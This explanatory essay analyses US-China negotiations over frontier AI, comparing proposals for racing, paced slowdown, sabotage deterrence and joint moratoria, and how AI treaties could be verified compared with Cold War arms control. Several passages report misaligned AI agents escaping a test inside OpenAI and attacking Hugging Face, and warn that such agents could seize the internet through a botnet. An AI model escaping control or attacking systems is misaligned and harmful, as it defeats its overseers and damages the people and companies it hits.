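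Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent attacks an American power company by mistake, a quick and detailed warning could persuade American officials that nobody ordered the attack. The warning will be more convincing if the two sides have already used the channel honestly for smaller incidents.

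Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the AI dialogue in September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. On 30 November the American government warned its companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and the next day China's commerce ministry accused Washington of smearing China. Military talks have continued alongside these disputes. Officers from both countries met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

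## Proposals for negotiating while developing AI

The agreements the United States and China have reached so far leave both free to build better models. Several writers have proposed agreements that go further. They disagree mainly about how much each country should build before it has a deal.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should build a decisive lead and then negotiate. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for American companies to start using up part of their lead now. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes a negotiated joint slowdown. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) and *Against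 racing to AGI* argue for cooperating instead of racing at all.

| Approach | What countries build meanwhile | Offer to the rival | If the rival refuses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a lead, then negotiate | The US builds as fast as it can | A share of the benefits, and no interference | The US wins anyway | The rival will see that it has lost and accept this |
| Slow down within a lead | American companies build more slowly, and chip controls slow China | Agreements in steps, starting with bioweapons | American companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead | The lead is long enough to be useful |
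| Threaten sabotage | Both build anything short of a bid for dominance | To leave ordinary projects alone | Sabotage | Each can recognise a bid and stop it without a war |
| Slow down together | Both build at an agreed pace | The same limit for both | The race goes on | Both can measure the pace |
| Agree before racing | Both build AI, but not superintelligence | Mutual restraint | Racing may become the better choice | Both fear a disaster more than they want to win |

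### Building a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, by about 2030. He thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He argued that the United States would need a lead of a year or two, rather than two months, to be able to slow down at the most dangerous stage. He proposed that once China could see it was going to lose, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits and leave the Chinese government alone, and in return China would accept limits on dangerous AI.

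In Aschenbrenner's proposal, the United States would keep its lead rather than trade it away, and the lead is supposed to make refusal pointless. But the offer is hard to time. While the lead is small, China has a strong reason to hurry. Once the lead is decisive, nothing forces the United States to keep its promises, and Chinese leaders would know that in advance. *Against racing to AGI* identifies the same problem as a cause of preventive war, which is more likely if a country cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Aschenbrenner wanted to make the offer early enough to prevent a last-ditch attack, but an early offer comes before China is sure that it has lost.

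The plan also depends on China already racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American sprint could draw China into a race that the United States might then lose.

### Amodei's slowdown within the lead

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

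The first step Amodei (2026) proposes is to place independent evaluators inside each company. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

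The first two steps don't need China's agreement, but China limits how far they can go. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pass them, take the risks the Americans were avoiding, and perhaps give China military dominance.

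Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six or seven months behind, so a slowdown that used up the whole lead would provide about half a year. Getting even one extra year would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

Amodei wants the United States to increase its lead over China by ending sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them to China, and by acting against smuggling, distillation and the renting of chips abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible". Anthropic has argued that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the existing controls.

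ChinaTalk gives a different reason for optimism, which is that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies as well. Chinese companies save effort by distilling American models and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

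But ChinaTalk acknowledges that holding back releases is not pacing, because the companies' internal models would keep improving. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. Limits on computing power or automated research would do more to reduce that kind of danger, but ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under them, though probably not all of it.

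The strongest objection is that the plan gives China little reason to join. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry rejected it within two days. In his second essay, Amodei still wanted the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China would face the controls whether or not it cooperated. In 1979, by contrast, NATO told the Soviet Union what it could do to prevent the new missiles. China could also restrict rare earth exports again, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

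Amodei could reply that the controls are meant to buy time, not to persuade anyone, and that China may still want a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons for its own sake. That reply is reasonable for narrow agreements, but it doesn't help with a joint limit on the pace of development, which a slowdown of more than a few months would need.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks a leading company has more power to spread good safety practices. His proposed law would limit that acceleration directly, with speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development.

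### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spies and cyberattacks, and could end by bombing data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that countries were already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to damage.

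"Superintelligence Strategy" also used the threat of attack on AI projects to argue against plans like Aschenbrenner's. It argued that a crash programme to build superintelligence would be hard to hide, and saw no reason why China would wait for it to succeed. Under the paper's proposal, both countries could keep building ordinary AI, including for their armed forces. Governments would say in advance what would provoke an attack and how far it might go, and would build data centres away from cities. The threat could help negotiators, because a country that let others inspect its projects would be less likely to have them attacked.

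MAIM is more dangerous than nuclear deterrence because a country has to attack first, based on a forecast of what its rival is building, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. American forecasts during the missile gap were badly wrong, even though missiles are large and can be photographed. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead.

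Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of real bids but raise a false alarm over 20 per cent of ordinary projects. For every ten projects, they would raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones, so two alarms in three would be false. A government would still attack after every alarm if it thought being dominated was more than three times as bad as an attack and its consequences.

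The victim of a false alarm would know it had done nothing to provoke the attack, and might retaliate. Rendall and colleagues also describe the fear that a superintelligent AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might strike early in a crisis, even if it was wrong. Sabotage that stays secret and can pass for a technical fault is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent because the rival may not know that anyone has carried out a threat.

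### A negotiated joint slowdown

A joint slowdown, the aim of *AI 2040: Plan A*, would remove the limit that the American lead puts on Amodei's plan. The third step of his plan could lead to one. In the New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Aditya Sinha writes that Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the levels in between is a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement, modeled on the SALT agreements. Sinha replies that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but nobody can measure the speed of self-improvement from outside.

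The same limit would not affect both countries equally. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries halve their speed. China would still be behind by the same amount of progress, but would need 14 months to cover it. China would probably want permission to catch up first, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and this may be the hardest term to negotiate.

Both sides would also keep developing AI while they negotiated, and they might reach a dangerous level of capability before they reached an agreement. The first SALT talks took 30 months. If Amodei's botnet is 12 months away at the present pace, companies would have to slow to 40 per cent of that pace on the first day of talks of that length to avoid reaching it before the talks ended. If it is six months away, they would have to slow to 20 per cent. Few governments would accept cuts that deep before knowing whether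 their rival would agree to anything.

Negotiators can move much faster when they ask for less. In 1991, Gorbachev answered Bush's arms cuts with his own in eight days, though both men were giving up weapons they no longer much wanted. Two governments could start with a short pause in the most dangerous work, such as letting AI run its own training, and use that time to work out the details of a longer agreement.

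A slowdown also has to make AI safer, and the argument that it might not is stronger than supporters of a slowdown sometimes admit. *Against racing to AGI* presents this argument fairly, though it rejects racing. Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, and powerful models may be able to do some of the research themselves, so slowing AI down could slow safety research almost as much.

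Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he describes today's models as a gold mine for safety researchers. If he is right, a slowdown now would be much more useful than one in 2023. If the worst problems appear only in much more powerful models, researchers will have less to study during a slowdown.

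### Agreeing before racing any further

Most arguments for racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this view, which it opposes, with this table, in which the first country's payoff comes first. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Katzke and Futerman think these payoffs leave out the consequences of the racers' own beliefs. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, rivals might go to war to stop a country from building it, the winner might lose control of it, and the few people in charge of it could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. The more strongly a government believes superintelligence would bring such power, the more dangerous it should consider the race. They conclude that the contest is a trust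 dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that winning the race may be worth less than it seems, because building AGI first might not let a country dominate the others. The paper accepts that racing could be justified if a country were certain that its opponent would race, but argues that such certainty is unwarranted.

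In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues worked out when self-interest alone would favour a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth less, depending on how much the winner gains over the loser. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win.

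A simplified version, in which only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, shows how much depends on the estimates. If the rival pauses, a state level with it is assumed to have a 50 per cent chance of winning by pausing too and a 90 per cent chance by racing. A state far behind is assumed to have a 1 per cent chance by pausing and a 10 per cent chance by racing. The table gives the value of C above which a state prefers to pause if its rival does.

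| Situation | Pausing is better if C is above |
|---|---|
| Level with the rival; the loser gets nothing | 2.0 |
| The same, but the loser gets 0.3 | 1.1 |
| The same as the first row, but racing carries a 5 per cent risk | 7.9 |
| The same as the first row, but pausing leaves a 5 per cent risk | 3.2 |
| Follower far behind; the loser gets nothing | 5.0 |
| The same, but the loser gets 0.3 | 3.2 |

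The probability of losing control matters most. If people put the risk from racing at 5 per cent instead of 15, a catastrophe has to be about four times as bad to justify a pause. The 15 per cent is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. Sinha wrongly calls it a survey median. Many of those researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, some of which would remain even if countries developed AI slowly. This remaining danger also weakens the case for a pause, as the fourth row shows.

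The follower's figures are a reason not to build a larger lead. A country that is far behind has almost no chance of winning if it is careful, so it gives up more by pausing and must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. If China believed it, Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits would help by making losing less bad.

If an agreement stopped both countries from finishing and were worth 0.5 to each, a follower with a 10 per cent chance of winning would accept it whatever the value of C. A leader that was certain to win would accept it only if C were above about 2.3, so the leader may be the one that refuses.

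The New Indian Express applies the model of Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan and places it in a situation they call "subversion", where the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Sinha argues that China would stop racing if it feared a catastrophe more, not if it had fewer chips. The figures above support him on China's willingness to pause. But if China did race, chip controls could still make it less likely to win, which is a large part of why Amodei wants them.

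The remaining estimate is the chance that the rival complies. With two level states, no consolation for the loser and C at 5, the simplified model gives these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.58, 0.09 |
| **Race** | 0.09, −0.58 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 38 per cent likely to pause. That threshold rises to 67 per cent if C is only 3 and falls to 14 per cent if C is 10. If its rival were certain to race, a state would pause only if C were above about 22.

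Roussel and colleagues think people's estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls. But most of their evidence comes from researchers and the public, and the people who would have to agree to a moratorium, including President Trump, may judge C differently.

Even if two governments feared a catastrophe equally, either might sign a moratorium and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. Suppose each government thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to comply if inspectors can check and 50 per cent likely if they can't. If C is 5, both would pause with or without inspectors, but if C is 3, they would pause only with inspectors.

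## How AI differs from missiles as a subject of agreement

Inspectors can make a moratorium more reliable only if they have something to inspect. The main Cold War treaties limited large objects that took more than a year to build. An agreement on frontier AI would limit computer programs, which run on computers that also have ordinary uses.

| | Missiles and warheads | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
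| **What outsiders can count** | Silos, submarines and bombers, but not warheads | Large data centres and, with access, chips, but not what a model can do |
| **Time needed for a breach** | About a year and a half to build a silo | A few months for a large training run |
| **How fast a lead changes** | The Soviet Union took about ten years to pass the US in ICBMs | The median lead among companies lasts about seven weeks |
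| **Who must agree** | Two governments, for the main treaties | At least two governments and several companies |
| **Who builds** | Governments, through contractors | Mostly private companies |
| **What a thief gains** | A design, which still needs factories | A finished model, which needs only chips to run on |
| **Danger from one's own system** | Accidents and false alarms | The model itself may attack others or escape control |

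An inspector who visited once a year would probably see a new missile silo before it was finished, but could miss an entire AI training run. AI inspectors would therefore need reliable records of what the chips had done since the last visit.

The number of parties also matters. Suppose a company will hold back only if all its rivals do, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is 90 per cent with one rival but only 59 per cent with five.

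Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons themselves but have less control over the leading AI companies. A government may also hesitate to regulate those companies strictly because it wants them to stay ahead. He suggests that the great powers could still use Osgood's GRIT. Its conciliatory steps would have to be ones a rival can check, such as opening a data centre to visitors. A pause in training is a poor choice because outsiders can't easily tell whether it has happened.

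### What governments could see without inspectors

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to what each government could learn without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about a new one. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its military stores were.

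In the Cold War, satellites allowed each side to count the other's silos, so SALT I needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded when Johnson's 1964 freeze had failed. Better satellites are probably only part of the explanation, because the United States had satellite photographs well before 1964 and the freeze would have locked in the American lead. Good monitoring also isn't enough for a deal, since each side could observe the other's MIRV flight tests and they still didn't ban MIRVs.

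The missiles that the INF Treaty banned were mobile and hard to find, so the treaty needed inspectors. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. It later proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. AI inspectors would need a similar device that checks one fact about a data centre and reveals nothing else.

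### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the side doing the monitoring gains a military advantage.

Suppose a country gains 10 points if it secretly breaks a deal and gets away with it, and loses 5 if the rival catches it. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 67 per cent. The rival's spies and satellites provide a 40 per cent chance, and inspectors can raise it. But for every 10 percentage points they add, inspectors also reveal secrets worth 1 point to the rival, which will break the deal itself if it can gain more than 3 points by exploiting them. Inspectors can therefore safely raise the chance of detection to 70 per cent, which is just above the 67 per cent needed, so a deal is possible. If they revealed secrets worth 2 points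 for every 10 percentage points, the safe maximum would be 55 per cent, and no level of inspection would keep both sides from breaking the deal.

China might object to a full count of its chips because the count would show how few it has, the same reason Britain objected to inspections. The count could also expose smuggled chips. American companies would worry more about the theft of their models and methods.

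How reliably monitoring must detect cheating also depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none. Similarly, a limit on the size of training runs may need less strict monitoring than a moratorium, because a secret run slightly above the limit would matter less than a secret attempt at superintelligence after everyone else had stopped.

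A neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether each side was complying, but both sides would have to trust it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the CIA penetrated the UN teams looking for banned weapons in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq kept obstructing inspections even after suspending its weapons programmes, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Beijing would have similar doubts about American evaluators in Chinese laboratories, however independent they were.

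### What AI inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how governments could monitor projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the projects a country declared followed the rules. They would also have to confirm that it had no undeclared projects, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of check:

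| Check | How it would work | How ready it was in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip security features** | Each chip keeps a record of what it ran | Some features common, but not secure enough against a determined state | Users must trust the chip's supplier |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Needed development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
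| **Power meters and other sensors** | Inspectors estimate total computing and compare it with declared projects | Needed development | A company could disguise one project as another |
| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report breaches confidentially | Nearly ready | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready | People can lie |
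| **Intelligence agencies** | Each government uses spies and intercepts | Available | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose the sensors show that a data centre's 10,000 chips were busy for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. The company declares projects that should have needed 700,000. Inspectors would ask about the other 200,000, enough to run about 2,200 chips for the whole period. They would also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared projects on computers that both sides trusted, to check whether the results matched.

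The difficulty is estimating how much computing a project should need. If the estimate for a project of 900,000 chip-days could be wrong by 10 per cent, a company could hide 90,000 chip-days, the equivalent of running 1,000 chips for 90 days. By comparison, DeepSeek said it trained V3 on about 2,000 chips.

Satellites can help find a large data centre, but a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement. Records kept by the chips themselves would be more informative, but China or the United States would have to trust records from chips designed in the other country.

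A treaty could also require safety tests before a company releases a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats proving that test results are authentic as a separate task from locating chips or ruling out large training runs. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company released the model they had tested, not a more dangerous version. They would also need the right tests. Baker and colleagues caution that governments could verify compliance with a technical rule perfectly and still not know whether the rule made anyone safer.

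They think governments could eventually rely on these checks, but that until much more research and testing is done, a determined state could probably evade the technical ones. No agreement the United States and China had reached by November 2026 uses any of these checks. The closest arrangement is the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators, which is voluntary and covers only the companies' own systems. A treaty in 2026 would therefore have had to rely mostly on spies, whistleblowers and interviews.

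### Better algorithms and secret models

Counting chips becomes less useful as companies learn to do more with each one. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 5,000 next year and 625 in four years. If a treaty kept its limit at 10,000 chips, after four years a company could legally train a model that would take 160,000 chips with today's methods.

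Negotiators could lower the limit every year. But Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to monitor thousands of chips, and 625 could be hidden in many more places. The companies might also disagree about how quickly algorithms were improving, since each would know most about its own. A company that secretly made a large improvement could pull ahead without breaking the treaty, much as MIRVs let the superpowers add warheads without adding launchers.

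Hardware checks also reveal little about models that companies use only internally. An inspector might confirm that a company had trained a model of a permitted size without learning how capable the model was or how staff were using it. Safety tests before release would not prevent accidents inside a company, like the Hugging Face attack. Governments could require tests before a company used a model internally, but inspectors would then need earlier access to the company's most valuable secrets. Secrecy also gives a cheater time to build a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

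Theft also weakens the checks, because a country that stole a model would not need the large training run that inspectors were looking for. The Soviet Union learned a great deal about the atomic bomb from Klaus Fuchs, but it still had to build the plants to make one. A country with a stolen AI model would need only enough chips to run it. Inspectors would be more likely to notice if the country used the model on a large scale, since serving millions of people takes many chips.

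### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a more general reason to doubt that arms control can work for AI. It compares 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them.

| | Used for a few things | Used for many things |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles | Warships, combat aircraft |
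| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology | Drones, cyber weapons, space technology |

Governments found it easiest to limit technologies like those in the top left box. They almost never managed to limit those in the bottom right box, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Catching cheating on these technologies requires intrusive inspections, but those inspections would reveal secrets about much of the rival's economy and armed forces.

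Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But they learn little there about the country's army or navy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but didn't mention any wider military danger.

AI has both problems, according to Vaynman and Volpe. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject the popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. An army might convert civilian AI software to military use within hours, and inspectors who examined a model closely enough to detect this could learn about many other systems that use the same model. They note that Anthropic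 had already deployed Claude in a top secret government environment by November 2024.

They suggested in 2023 that governments should restrict how countries use such technologies rather than which ones they possess. The American and Chinese understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is one such agreement. The weakness of these agreements is that one side may discover the other's breach only after the damage is done. In 2025 they added that leading countries and companies could form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it separate hardware or a hidden digital mark. They point out that the superpowers made missiles easier to distinguish from space rockets by putting them in underground silos. But the superpowers did that to protect the missiles from attack. A country that wanted to cheat on AI would have no such reason to keep its military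 systems recognisable, and could leave off the mark.

Vaynman and Volpe go further than their evidence allows when they call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable". They classified the 24 technologies themselves and acknowledge that politics also affects whether governments reach agreements. Sensors that reveal less could make some inspections acceptable, as in the INF talks.

Coe and Vaynman's argument is also mainly about separating military AI from civilian AI, which a limit on every large training run would not require. They mention a similar option from the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. That ban would have been easy to check but far too expensive. A limit on AI training would also sacrifice civilian benefits, but it could apply only to the few largest projects and leave existing models in use.

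### Why an AI agreement might be easier

The largest AI projects are in some ways easier to monitor than warheads. A country can hide a warhead in a bunker, but thousands of chips need a building, a lot of electricity and people to run them. Many of those people work for private companies, and some have already warned the public about AI's dangers. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening when civilian firms own the sites and there are few military secrets to expose. This probably applies more to a data centre built to train models than to one that also serves an army.

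The danger from a country's own AI could also make cheating less tempting. In the example above, suppose a secret AI project that escapes detection also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which the cheater loses 20 points. The expected gain from undetected cheating falls from 10 points to 4, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67 to 44 per cent. Spies and satellites already provide a 40 per cent chance, so inspectors would have to add very little.

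This works only if the potential cheater believes in the danger. If its leaders put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, the required chance of detection is still about 66 per cent. Joint research that persuaded both governments of the risks could therefore partly replace inspections. Baker and colleagues think a serious accident might persuade them faster, and cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis. The accidents of 2026 led OpenAI and others to pause, but the United States and China did not agree to any limits on training.

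Willingness to make a deal may matter more than any of these checks. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that governments have to be open to a bargain before its enforcement is worth discussing. Vaynman's later research, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), finds that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise is an example. If a similar opportunity arises for AI, negotiators will have to either wait or use only the checks that engineers have already built and tested.
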